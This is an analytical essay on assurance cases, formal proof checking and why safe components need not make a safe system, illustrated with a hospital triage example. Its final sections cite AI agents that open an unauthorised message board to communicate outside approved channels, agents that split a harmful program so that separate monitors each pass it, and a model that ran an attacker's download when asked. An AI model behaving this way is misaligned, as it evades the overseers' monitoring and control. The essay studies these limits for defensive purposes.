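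Kelly's method relies on people to check the result. Denney and Pai argue that informal notations have held back automation. Their toolset at NASA, AdvoCATE, formally defines argument structures so that software can assemble them and verify some of their properties. They and their colleagues have used it on unmanned aircraft. Bate and Kelly (2003) note that modularity also requires a system architecture designed for properties such as independence between parts.

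DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, starts from the system's design in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024). McGeorge and Glomsrud write a pair (A, G), called a contract, for each property that a component should provide. They then record which guarantee or outside condition is supposed to satisfy each assumption. This relation is called a refinement, and it holds if the assumption follows from that guarantee or condition. The assurance case has one module for each component, containing the argument from its assumptions to its guarantees, and one for each refinement. A radar specialist can then write the radar module without learning the theory of contracts.

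In the worked example, the system depends on its third component, the third on the second, and the second on the system. The loop is harmless because the second component relies on one of the system's assumptions about the outside world, and the argument runs only from this assumption to the system's guarantee.

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) tried the approach on an autonomous ferry in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*. They had first attempted a single case for safe navigation, but gave up because it needed too many claims with too many dependencies, and because responsibility was spread across companies that did not necessarily want to show each other the details. The contracts for the ferry's motion planner fit together roughly as follows.

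| Assumption of the motion planner | Guarantee offered elsewhere |
|---|---|
| It has a valid route and a safe minimum distance | Whoever deploys the ferry configures both |
| It receives all estimated data on obstacles | The situational awareness system provides predicted data on obstacles |
| It receives all data on the ferry's own state | The situational awareness system provides all such data |
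| The positioning system moves the ferry into the desired state | The positioning system does this if it receives a target |

The planner assumes "all estimated" obstacle data, but the situational awareness system guarantees "predicted" data, without the word "all". The difference may only be shorthand in an outline. If it isn't, the situational awareness system could meet its guarantee while missing a kayak, and the planner would lack the data to avoid it. Whoever writes the refinement module would have to settle which meaning is intended.

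The positioning system needs a target from the planner, so the last row is circular if the planner's guarantee of safe targets depends on the positioning system. It is not circular if only the planner's other guarantee, that the ferry keeps its distance, depends on that system. A reviewer could not tell which is true from a list of assumptions for each component, which is a good reason to write a separate pair for each guarantee, as DNV's definition requires. The situational awareness system also assumes something about how obstacles near the ferry's location look and behave. No other component in the outline guarantees this, so the assumption would go into R.

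McGeorge and Glomsrud suggest examining each contract and refinement separately. For a contract, the reviewer asks whether the guarantee could be false even if all the assumptions were true, and for a refinement, whether the assumption could be false even if the guarantee meant to satisfy it were true. A reviewer who asked the second question about the nurse assumption and the workflow guarantee would find the gap immediately. The teams can close such a gap by improving the component or by relaxing the assumption, which usually requires a change elsewhere in the system.

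This works only if someone has written the assumption down. In their 2024 paper, McGeorge and Glomsrud say that verifying the modules and refinements is enough to justify confidence in the system's guarantees, but they rely on subject experts to verify that the contracts are complete. The hospital could not have used contract theory to discover that nurses might defer to a screen.

### Reusable theories in Assurance 2.0

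Assurance 2.0 offers some help with missing assumptions. In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues describe tools that build cases from "theories", which are reusable sub-cases that experts develop and review in advance. Each theory specifies preconditions, required evidence and the standard objections to arguments of its kind. Anyone who applies it must meet the preconditions, supply the evidence, and either refute each objection or accept it and justify the remaining risk.

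A theory of two-stage screening, for example, might require a miss rate for the first stage, a miss rate for the second stage among the cases the first got wrong, and a side-claim that no case can bypass both. One of its standard objections would be that the first result may influence the second examiner. If the hospital had used such a theory, the claim about nurses who see the rating would have appeared as a blank to fill in, provided the experts had thought of the objection.

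To compare terms, the tools record each claim as an object, a property and an environment. They check that these match wherever somebody applies a theory, and they look for conflicting properties when a case combines several theories. If the hospital recorded the trial's environment as "rating hidden" and daily practice as "rating visible", software could detect the mismatch. It would miss the difference if two teams both entered "complete" as a property of the data but meant different things by it.

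Authors can either copy a sub-case into the main argument or assess it separately and use only its top claim, as a mathematician uses a lemma. The second option keeps the main argument short, but the main argument must also state the sub-case's assumptions. The result also depends on how the author labels a gap. Under the rules that Varadarajan and colleagues give, the software treats an assumption as true unless it has a defeater (a recorded doubt), but treats an unsupported claim as unproved. If the hospital entered the 10% limit as an assumption, the software could derive the 0.1% claim without stating that it depends on the limit. If the hospital entered the limit as an unsupported claim, the 0.1% claim would be unproved, and readers would not learn that only support for the limit was missing. An unresolved defeater on the assumption has the same effect, because it makes the assumption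 unproved. Neither result is the pair (R, T), so the authors would still have to write out the conditional claim.

### Automatic composition for machine-learning systems

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a Composable Assurance Framework that joins safety evidence automatically each time a team builds a new version, to keep up with frequent changes to data and models. The unit is an assertion with six fields: the property, a description in words, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field contains a digital fingerprint of the exact dataset or model that the team tested, so nobody can reuse an old result for a new version unnoticed.

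Three kinds of rule combine the assertions. Propagation rules carry an assertion through a change such as training. For example, a model trained on a dataset with no personal information could still memorise individual records, so the rule replaces the yes-or-no assertion about the data with a measured score for how well the model resists memorisation. Aggregation rules combine assertions about parallel components, and dependency rules make one property conditional on others.

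Zhao's case study is a chatbot that retrieves documents and bases its answers on them. The original collection has 8,000 documents and an accuracy score of 0.95. The team adds 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with a score of 0.80. A propagation rule takes the average, weighted by the number of documents:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

The framework uses this figure instead of fully re-evaluating the merged collection. The arithmetic is right if the score is the share of accurate documents and the two collections don't overlap, but the result does not measure the accuracy of what the chatbot retrieves. If half of the retrieved documents came from the new source, their average score would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875. To use 0.92 for the answers, a team would have to assume that the chatbot draws on the two sources in proportion to their size, and the rule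 does not state this assumption.

Zhao also suggests, as a conservative rule, giving an ensemble of two models the lower of their robustness scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. Suppose the score is the share of attacked images that a model classifies correctly, and the ensemble is right only when both models are. If the models fail on different images, the ensemble could be right on as few as 40% of the images. The rule is safe only with a side-claim about how the ensemble votes and where its members fail.

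The dependency rule for a "truthful" chatbot has a similar gap. Zhao's formula makes verified data and good retrieval necessary for truthfulness. The sample code treats them as sufficient once the software has verified them, even though a chatbot can retrieve an accurate document and still misreport it.

The case study continues after release, when the chatbot's factual error rate rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have started asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. The framework alerts the engineers because the team's policy requires a rate below 3%. It also restores the previous version because the rate has passed 4%. Monitoring could catch in this way that an assumption has stopped being true, here the assumption that users ask about topics the documents cover. But the older version might do no better on the new topics.

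Zhao calls the study a proof of concept and says its value lies in its "illustrative depth, not its breadth". The study follows one chatbot through the process and does not compare the calculated 0.92 with a fresh measurement of the merged documents. It does not test whether the rules work for other systems, or whether they would let through a system that a human reviewer would stop.

Zhao acknowledges that the framework works best with evidence that is certain and easy to quantify, and proposes adding signed expert reviews for other evidence. An open assumption has no measured value and no adequate evidence, so two of the six fields would be empty. The software would approve the triage assistant without an assertion about nurses who see the rating, unless the hospital's release policy specifically required one.

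## What a formally checked argument structure proves

A proof checker is software that verifies a proof line by line. In an assurance case, it checks the argument skeleton, which is the inference structure without the evidence. Each claim that rested directly on evidence becomes a premise. In the triage case, the trial report, the staffing audit and the comparison of admissions would drop out, and the claims they support would stay as premises. The checker can also work with an open assumption, even if there is no evidence for it, as long as the case includes it as a premise.

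According to McGeorge and Glomsrud, ISO/IEC 15026 defines an inference as a step that derives a claim from sub-claims under a specified context. A proof checker uses only the definitions and premises entered into it, so the argument's writers must state any relevant context as one or the other. If the check succeeds, the argument is valid, meaning that the top claim follows from the listed premises. The argument is sound only if those premises are also true, which the check does not examine.

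### The triage skeleton as a theorem

Suppose the model rates a share m of urgent patients low, and nurses who see the rating miss a share n of those patients. Let h be the share of all urgent patients whom the hospital misses. The skeleton has four premises.

| Premise | In words | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. m ≤ 0.01 | The model rates at most 1% of urgent patients low | Model module's guarantee |
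| 2. n ≤ 0.1 | Nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of those patients | Open |
| 3. n ≥ 0 | A share cannot be negative | Accepted fact |
| 4. h = m × n | The share missed is the product of the two rates | Follows from the workflow module's guarantee and the side-claim |

The theorem is that if all four premises are true, then h ≤ 0.001. The proof takes one line:

h = m × n ≤ 0.01 × n ≤ 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

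The equation is premise 4. The first inequality uses premises 1 and 3, and the second uses premise 2.

The theorem is false without premise 3, which most people would leave out as too obvious to mention. If m and n could both be −1, premises 1 and 2 would be true and h would be 1, so the hospital would miss everyone.

The same strictness would have exposed the gap in the hospital's first diagram, which based the top claim only on the three modules' guarantees. Those guarantees allow m = 0.01 and n = 0.5, which gives h = 0.005. Software can often find such a counterexample automatically, and the hospital would have had to state a limit on n to rule it out.

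### Monotonicity and cut

Logicians write Γ ⊢ C when C can be proved from a list of premises Γ. Monotonicity is the rule that adding premises never makes a provable conclusion unprovable, so if Γ ⊢ C, then Γ, A ⊢ C for any A. The old proof still works because it doesn't need to use A. If the hospital adds the premise that half its nurses joined this year, h ≤ 0.001 still follows.

The conclusion would follow even if the hospital added the result of a bad second trial, n = 0.3, as a premise. The premises would then contradict each other, so the theorem would be true but worthless. To account for the trial, the hospital has to remove the 10% limit, and then the proof fails.

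Defeasible reasoning is not monotonic, which means that new information can overturn a conclusion. *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) repeats a standard example. We conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird and birds can fly, but we withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. In a deductive argument, the conclusion would still follow from the premises, and the premise that birds can fly would be false. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid deductive argument therefore has to reject at least one premise.

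The cut rule lets an author replace an assumed premise with a proof of it. If Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, then Γ, Δ ⊢ C. The rule holds because the proof of A can be written out before the proof of C, and each use of A as a premise in the second proof can then refer to the last line of the first.

Suppose the model team proves m ≤ 0.01 from three premises: the data are complete, the model gave a low rating to at most 1% of the urgent patients in the test set, and the model errs as often on the hospital's patients as on those in the test set. The cut rule lets us replace premise 1 with these three, and h ≤ 0.001 then follows from the longer list of premises. The rule for R, the set of remaining assumptions, is based on this replacement.

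The cut rule also shows what goes wrong when modules support each other in a circle. If the model team proves its limit by assuming the nurses' limit, and the nursing team proves its limit by assuming the model's, combining the two proofs only derives the model's limit from itself. The model's limit therefore remains an open assumption.

Defeasible steps cannot be chained this way. If Tweety is a penguin, then Tweety is a bird, and being a bird is a good reason to think that Tweety can fly, but being a penguin is not.

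### Open premises and conditional theorems

Validity, like both rules, doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. The missing nurse trial therefore doesn't make the argument invalid, but it does limit what the hospital can assert.

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, shows how an assumption a enters a step that leads from premises p to a claim c. The following two statements are equivalent:

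a IMPLIES (p IMPLIES c)

(a AND p) IMPLIES c

Authors can therefore move an assumption between the list of premises and the conclusion. If the hospital moves the nurse limit into the conclusion, its theorem states that, given premises 1, 3 and 4, if n ≤ 0.1 then h ≤ 0.001. This is a conditional theorem, whose proof does not establish that n ≤ 0.1.

If n is 0.15 in a second trial, the theorem remains true but no longer supports the top claim. The hospital might still meet its target, because if the model rated only 0.5% of urgent patients low, 0.075% would be missed.

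Formal proofs in mathematics can also leave assumptions open. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) comes with proofs written in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The Lean files omit proofs of most of the earlier results that the paper cites. Formal deductions that need one of these results take it as a hypothesis, so a reader who doubts the result can still accept that the conclusion follows from it.

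However, the condition has to stay visible in the theorem statement. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) warns that a missing argument still needs to be verified even if a special axiom or a placeholder replaces it. If the hospital wrote the 10% limit as an axiom in a separate file, the theorem would read "h ≤ 0.001", with no "if". A reader would have to look up the axioms behind the proof to learn that the result depends on the nurses.

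### Rushby's division of labour

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, asks how confident anyone could be that a human reviewer would notice a slight alteration that made a sound safety case unsound. He proposes letting software check the reasoning, which in a safety case is long but simple, so that experts can spend their time on whatever needs judgement.

Rushby's example is a control system with three hazards. One premise is a general rule that a system is safe if it handles every hazard, and another is that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. No software can confirm the second premise, so Rushby writes it as an implication: if the hazard analysis document is good, then these are the only hazards. Reviewers who accept the document add "the document is good" as an axiom, and the software derives whatever follows. PVS, a theorem prover from SRI International, can then list every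 axiom the proof used, including each approval. The triage case would need the implication "if the report on the second trial is good, then n ≤ 0.1", but the hospital has no such report for reviewers to approve.

In the 2013 paper, Rushby separates logic doubt, which concerns the reasoning, from epistemic doubt, which concerns whether the premises describe the system accurately and completely. He argues that formal verification can largely eliminate logic doubt and let reviewers concentrate on epistemic doubt. He gives each premise a switch that represents a defeater. A reviewer can turn on the switch to disable the premise and see whether the proof still succeeds.

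The reviewers in his example doubt that evidence about each of two hazards separately is enough when both occur together. They disable that premise, and the proof of safety fails. The developers add a second argument from experience with a similar system. The reviewers doubt that too, and the proof fails again. Eventually they accept that at least one of the two arguments is good, and the proof succeeds. But "at least one is good" is a new premise, and the software cannot check whether the reviewers were right to accept it.

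Rushby (2015) wants every step from sub-claims to a claim to be deductive, so that reviewers can check each step by itself. A defeasible step leaves a gap between the sub-claims and the claim. If the gap is negligible, the case's author could have called the step deductive. If another part of the case deals with the gap, reviewers cannot judge the step by itself.

He also argues that nobody can estimate how large the gap is. Some unstated assumption would close it, and an author who knew anything about that assumption should have written it down. The nurse claim is such an assumption. Once the hospital writes it down, the step becomes deductive and the doubt is about a premise, which a trial can test.

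Rushby acknowledges that deductive steps may be very hard to write, but replies that assurance may really be that hard, and that authors can choose intermediate claims that make the task easier, as mathematicians choose lemmas. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method of that name, also allows inductive steps, but only where they are absolutely necessary.

### Graydon's survey

Whether any of this makes safety cases better is an empirical question. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon looked for evidence in papers that proposed formalising such arguments. He searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument", reading only the first sixty results when a search returned many. He selected 72 papers by title and abstract, then kept 20 after reading the full texts. He made the selection alone and acknowledges that more researchers might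 have produced a more complete list.

Graydon found that several of the 20 papers claimed or suggested benefits from formalisation, but none gave substantial evidence for them. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checks would justify more confidence in a case's conclusion. Graydon also found no substantial evidence of a problem that formalisation could solve.

Graydon's main argument is about which kinds of error software can catch. A formal fallacy is a flaw in the form of an argument, so it remains visible when meaningless symbols replace all the terms. Examples are using the conclusion as a premise, or inferring A from B and "if A then B". An informal fallacy depends on meaning. Graydon gives a short program with the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that what is true of banks in this respect is true of each particular bank. The software concludes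 that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Each premise is true in some sense of "bank", but the argument mixes two senses.

The hospital could make the same mistake with n. If someone entered n ≤ 0.05 from the trial in which nurses did not see the rating, the software would accept a proof that h ≤ 0.0005, even though n would stand for one group of nurses in the evidence and another in the conclusion.

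Both sides of the debate cite a review by Greenwell and colleagues, who found fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined. Rushby takes this as a sign that human review is not very reliable and that mechanical support could help. Graydon went through the 45 fallacies they reported and found that none of the seven kinds was strictly formal. The most common were using the wrong reasons (16 instances) and fallacious use of language (10).

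A proof checker can stop an author from drawing an invalid conclusion from symbolic premises, but the author can still reach that conclusion by adding a bad rule. In Graydon's example, the rule is that a program meets its deadlines if someone has reviewed its code and it has passed its unit tests. The hospital could likewise make its first diagram pass the check by adding the premise "if the three guarantees are true, then h ≤ 0.001". A person would still have to notice that this premise is false.

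Another drawback of formal logic is that managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may be unable to read it. If their misunderstandings led to more errors than the checking software caught, formalisation could make a system less safe. Graydon proposes experiments to measure such effects. In one, some volunteers would review an argument for informal fallacies only, and others would review it for both formal and informal fallacies. Researchers would compare the time each group took and count the formal fallacies missed.

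The survey shows that evidence on whether formal checks help was missing, so they may still be useful. Three safety cases are also too few to show how common formal fallacies are.

### Proponents' replies

Rushby had conceded much of this before the survey. In 2010 he wrote that the value of the checks depends on whether faulty logic is a significant hazard in real safety cases, and he called experiments the most important task for the future. He was optimistic because theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had thought obvious or certain. When he formalised the control system example in 2013, he noticed that the paragraph on how carefully engineers had developed the software was poorly connected to the rest of the argument. A careful reader might have noticed this too, but it suggests that writing an argument formally can expose problems before any software checks it.

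In *Trusta*, Chen, Deng and Du (2023) make a stronger claim about their tool, which uses a language model to help translate claims into formulas that solvers then check. They report that in several industrial case studies the tool quickly found subtle problems that manual inspection typically misses. They are evaluating their own tool, however, and case studies are weaker evidence than the experiments Graydon proposed.

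Other proponents aim for less than full formalisation. In *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) accept that it is rarely possible to formalise a whole case, because formal methods depend on models that people validate informally. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a language for cases that combine proofs with informal evidence. The software guarantees that a case is well formed, consistent and traceable. Foster and colleagues tried it on Tokeneer, a benchmark based on a secure entry system.

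Authors can also prove a pattern of argument once and reuse it. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) includes a template that splits a claim about a set S into claims about smaller sets X₁, X₂ and so on. The paper calls the resulting argument sound if every member of S belongs to at least one of the smaller sets. In the usual logical sense, this condition makes the argument valid, and the argument is sound only if the claims about the smaller sets are also true. The template includes the condition as a side-claim, so an author cannot forget to state it but can still be wrong about whether it holds.

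Formalisation may require less effort now that language models can write proofs. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) presents ACCORD, a framework in which language models write and revise both specifications and proofs for C programs. It established memory safety for 259 functions, under stated contracts and assumptions. People then reviewed whether the formal statements matched the intended requirements, which took an estimated ten minutes to eight hours per case. These figures partly answer Graydon's question about the effort involved, but only for software, and do not indicate how long it would take to agree on a formal description of an emergency department.

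### What the symbols stand for

ACCORD's human review is necessary because a correct proof may prove the wrong statement. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses "semantic hallucination" for a formalisation by an AI system that passes Lean's checks but does not match the meaning of the original statement. The paper proposes an algorithm that reduces how much people have to read. Given a theorem, the algorithm discards whatever matters only to the proof and keeps the project's own definitions that could change what the theorem means. People still have to check those definitions against what they intended.

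In the triage theorem, h depends on the definition of a missed patient, which contains no time limit. A patient whose rating a nurse corrected after six hours would not count toward h, even if the correction came too late to help. The hospital could prove h ≤ 0.001, have excellent evidence for every premise, and still harm far more than 0.1% of its urgent patients through delay.

A formal check cannot establish that the premises are true. Software would accept the premise n ≤ 0.0001 just as it would accept n ≤ 0.1, and the hospital could then prove that it misses at most one urgent patient in a million. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what Lean's kernel has checked from the assumptions needed to apply a result to a deployed system. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the kernel, the definitions and the declared external assumptions.

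Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, use the term "schema" for the link between each symbol and the real events it represents. Inside the formal system the schema is a definition, so no proof can show that it is wrong, and somebody has to compare the model with the deployed system. Suppose the triage theorem treats each patient as having one rating, but the installed software rates patients again whenever new data arrive. The theorem would still be correct, but it would no longer describe the hospital, where a nurse could correct a low rating, leave, and never learn that the software had changed it back.

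### Whether the proof system is sound

Even if the symbols matched the hospital perfectly, the proof itself might not be trustworthy. Kang and Kim distinguish two conditions for trusting it: the theory must be consistent and the verifier must be sound. The theory, meaning the axioms and rules used in the proof, is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The verifier, the program that checks proofs, is sound if it accepts only genuine proofs in that theory. "Sound" has a different meaning when applied to an argument.

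Consistency is enough for a large class of statements, called Π₁ statements. These are statements that every case passes a test that a computer can always finish. One counterexample would refute such a statement, but if there are infinitely many cases, no finite number of passed tests can prove it. The triage theorem is a Π₁ statement if m, n and h are fractions, because simple arithmetic then shows whether any three values satisfy the premises and whether h is at most 0.001.

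A consistent theory with basic arithmetic never proves a false statement of the same kind as the triage theorem. If the triage theorem were false, there would be three particular fractions that satisfied its premises and made h greater than 0.001. Any theory with basic arithmetic could reproduce that calculation as a proof that the theorem is false. A theory that also proved the theorem would therefore be inconsistent.

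But the theory cannot prove its own consistency, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic. A stronger theory might prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency would be in question. Kang and Kim still consider the exchange worthwhile, because every proof in a theory depends on the same claim of consistency, which people have studied for a century, while each new system requires a new claim of safety.

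The verifier is a program, so it may contain errors even if the theory is consistent. Testing cannot show that it would reject every false proof. Kang and Kim mention three remedies: checking the proof again with an independent verifier, proving the verifier correct in another theory, and keeping its kernel small enough for people to inspect. These doubts hardly matter for the triage theorem, because anyone can check its one-line proof by hand. They matter more for a skeleton with thousands of steps, if software generated the proof and nobody has read it.

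## When safe parts do not make a safe whole

Suppose every module of a case has a true guarantee that its part of the system is safe. Whether the top claim follows from these guarantees is a question about the argument. A separate question is whether safety is a property that a system has whenever all its parts have it. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call such a property compositional.

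A property is compositional if the whole has it whenever all the parts do. Being lead-free is compositional, but weighing less than 10 kg is not, because two 6 kg parts make a 12 kg machine. Engineers can still write a modular argument about the machine's weight, in which each team guarantees an upper limit for its part and the top argument adds up the limits. The top argument also needs a premise that the list of parts is complete, since bolts and paint add weight too.

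Rushby points out in *Composition of Critical Properties* that no single component makes an aircraft safe, although one component can easily make it unsafe. Each module in a modular safety argument therefore needs to show more than that its own part is safe.

### A counterexample with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that safe parts can make an unsafe whole in a simple model of AI agents. A capability is something an agent can do, such as reading files. A capability hypergraph consists of a set V of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule is a pair (S, T) of sets of capabilities with no members in common. The rule means that having every capability in S also gives every capability in T. Each arrow in an ordinary graph starts from one capability, whereas a rule can require several.

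The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that an agent with the capabilities in A can eventually reach. We compute it by starting with A, adding T for every rule whose S is already included, and repeating until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F, the set of forbidden capabilities.

Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule:

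V = {u₁, u₂, f}, F = {f}, rule: ({u₁, u₂}, {f})

| Capabilities held | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| {u₁} | {u₁} | Yes |
| {u₂} | {u₂} | Yes |
| {u₁, u₂} | {u₁, u₂, f} | No |

For example, one agent might be able to read private files (u₁) and another to send data over the internet (u₂). Neither can leak the files (f) alone, but together they can.

The counterexample depends on a rule with more than one precondition. If every rule had a single precondition, any unsafe outcome the two agents could reach together would come from a chain of rules starting with one capability. The agent with that capability could follow the whole chain alone, so it would already have been unsafe.

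Checking every pair of agents isn't enough either. If f required three capabilities and each of three agents had a different one, every pair would be safe but the group would not. Despite the theorem, a reviewer who knows all the rules can check a group in this model by pooling its capabilities and computing the closure, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list.

A company can sometimes rule out an unsafe combination by checking agents one at a time. For example, it could ban every agent from sending data over the internet. No group of its agents would then have u₂, so none could reach f through this rule. Spera's conclusion is therefore too strong when it says that an architecture has no formal guarantee of system safety if its developers validate each component separately and then combine them. However, the ban would also exclude agents that could have used the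 internet safely.

The model also leaves out safeguards. In it, adding capabilities never makes a set safer, so every part of a safe system must itself be safe. The triage assistant doesn't fit this pattern, because its AI model alone may rate 1% of urgent patients low, ten times the share that the hospital may miss, and nurses are there to correct those ratings.

The paper's main theorem is easy to verify by hand, but another of its theorems is false. Spera claims that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. In the counterexample, adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to {u₁} gains two (u₂ and f).

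Spera concedes that the mathematical phenomenon is not new. It was already familiar in logic programming, and security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions to gain more access than any one permission allows. Spera claims to contribute a precise account of it for AI agents. Spera works at Minerva CQ and says that a provisional patent protects the paper's methods. The patent has no bearing on a proof this short, but it is a reason to want independent tests of whether the method is useful.

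### How often capabilities combine

The theorem's practical importance depends on how often rules have several preconditions. Spera checked 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, for conjunctive dependencies, where a step needs several things at once. At least one appeared in 383 records, or 42.6% (95% interval 39.4–45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

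The interval accounts for sampling error but not for labelling errors. In ToolBench, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and two people labelled a tenth of the records by hand as a check. Spera has not yet reported results for two other benchmarks that the paper describes.

These figures suggest that conjunctive dependencies are common, but most are probably harmless. For example, a travel assistant may need both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. Spera did not count how often a combination led to something forbidden, or how often the preconditions belonged to separately approved agents. Spera acknowledges that the data don't show that any safety incident occurred.

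Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, come closer to measuring the risk. They studied skills (add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities) from the public registry ClawHub. They defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained none of these combinations on their own. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of the pairs had a forbidden combination.

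The software that flagged these pairs is deliberately broad, so a human reviewer, assisted by two language models, audited 200 of the matches. From this audit, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of all matches are real risks (95% interval 11.3–27.4%). They project that about 4% of all pairs are risky, although this requires a further assumption about pairs with several matches.

A risky pair of skills may never cause harm, because the AI model running them decides whether to use them. Wang and colleagues directly asked models to download and run a program, as an attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5 at least started the download in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when they had no skills installed. The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the pair of skills.

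### Approving agents one at a time

Franco and Gershenson prove that a regulator cannot certify agents individually in such a way that two agents are safe together exactly when both are certified. If users may combine only certified agents, any choice of which agents to certify will allow some unsafe pair, rule out some safe pair, or both.

Suppose we have a set of senders and a set of receivers, each with a number. A sender passes its number to its partner and stops. A receiver does something dangerous if it receives its own number, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, and a sender and a receiver are safe together unless their numbers match.

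Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But the list then approves sender 1 with receiver 1, which is an unsafe pair.

The words "exactly when" matter because a cautious regulator could leave every receiver off the list and never approve an unsafe pair from this set, but would also reject many safe ones.

The result also applies only to certificates that amount to a yes or no. If each certificate included the agent's number and its role as sender or receiver, anyone could identify the unsafe pairs by comparing certificates. A module's interface in an assurance case can contain this kind of detail, but nobody can describe a real agent's behaviour so briefly.

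Franco and Gershenson also show that reviewers can in principle check a whole group of agents if the agents have limited memory, their tools always finish, and the reviewers can recognise a dangerous request. The group must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so a long enough simulation will show whether it ever makes such a request. But if each of five agents could be in 1,000 different states, the group could be in up to 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ states, which is far too many for a hospital to simulate.

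### The side-claim about interactions

In an assurance case, the step from "each part is safe" to "the whole is safe" needs a side-claim that the argument covers the interactions between parts. In Spera's example, the side-claim would be that no rule produces f from capabilities that different agents hold. That side-claim is false, which is how two true guarantees lead to a false conclusion. Without the side-claim, the step is invalid even if the system is safe.

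Kelly gives an example in GSN of an argument that a system is safe because each of its three functions is safe. He attaches a claim to this strategy that the functions are independent, and puts the argument for that claim in a separate module.

An author can write a useful side-claim by listing the ways the parts can affect one another, stating what must be true of each, and claiming that the list is complete. The completeness claim is usually the hardest to support, so it often remains open. The side-claim "no interaction between the parts is unsafe" would also make the step valid, but it is less useful because it restates most of the conclusion and a reviewer would not know how to check it.

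Authors may also overlook the side-claim because good results for each part look like evidence for the whole. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. They argue that benchmark scores for an AI model's fairness, robustness or alignment measure a component and do not by themselves establish that a system is safe.

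The Boeing 737 MAX 8 is one example. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was acceptable because it had performed well in a military tanker. The MAX 8 version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed. The tanker's record could not support a claim about how the subsystem and the airline pilots would work together.

### Giving interactions their own module

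To repair the argument, authors can add a module about interactions, as Kelly does for independence. This makes the step valid if the module guarantees the whole side-claim, and it makes somebody responsible for addressing interactions. However, the side-claim remains open until the module has adequate evidence. The University of York's *Controlling interactions between components* sets two objectives for that evidence: to identify how interactions could lead to unsafe behaviour, and to manage them so that they don't.

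*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) divides unexpected interactions into those that use an unanticipated pathway and those that involve unexpected behaviour on a known pathway. The module needs evidence about both.

The best evidence about pathways comes from a design that blocks all but the permitted ones. Aircraft engineers call this partitioning. Programs that share a computer run as if each had its own, so a faulty program cannot overwrite another's memory or take all the processing time. Partitioning can be enough to support a claim that no information flows from one part to another. If a system may release secret data only after a filter has cleaned it, partitioning can ensure that nothing bypasses the filter, but engineers still need evidence that the filter works.

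AI agents can create their own communication pathways. Franco and Gershenson discuss a hacking incident in which one agent opened an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A review of the authorised channels would not have covered that board, so the assurance module would also have needed evidence that the agents had no other way to communicate.

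Software can search known pathways for the conditions under which a design fails. In Rushby's example, two identical processors do the same calculation, and a checker raises an alarm if their results differ. The search found that the checker can miss a wrong result even if both processors work perfectly, because the part that distributes the input might send them different wrong values that happen to give the same result. Engineers can fix this by having the checker compare the inputs as well, but the distributor could still send both processors the same wrong value. Whoever uses the pair has to assume that this won't happen or find evidence that it is sufficiently unlikely.

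A search like this turns hidden interactions into stated assumptions, but only for parts that engineers include in the model. If the two processors shared a power supply that nobody had included, the search would miss a fault in it.

Testing combinations can supply more evidence. According to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), software engineers use combinatorial interaction testing to find faults that appear only under particular combinations of settings. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten components form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and testing every pair could miss a fault that appears only when three components interact.

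The people who write one module also need to know what happens inside the others. Franco and Gershenson show that two agents can split a harmful program between them so that neither half is harmful alone. If each agent has its own monitor, both halves pass, even if the monitors can recognise the complete program perfectly. The same problem arises when an AI developer and a hospital each review only their own side of a system.

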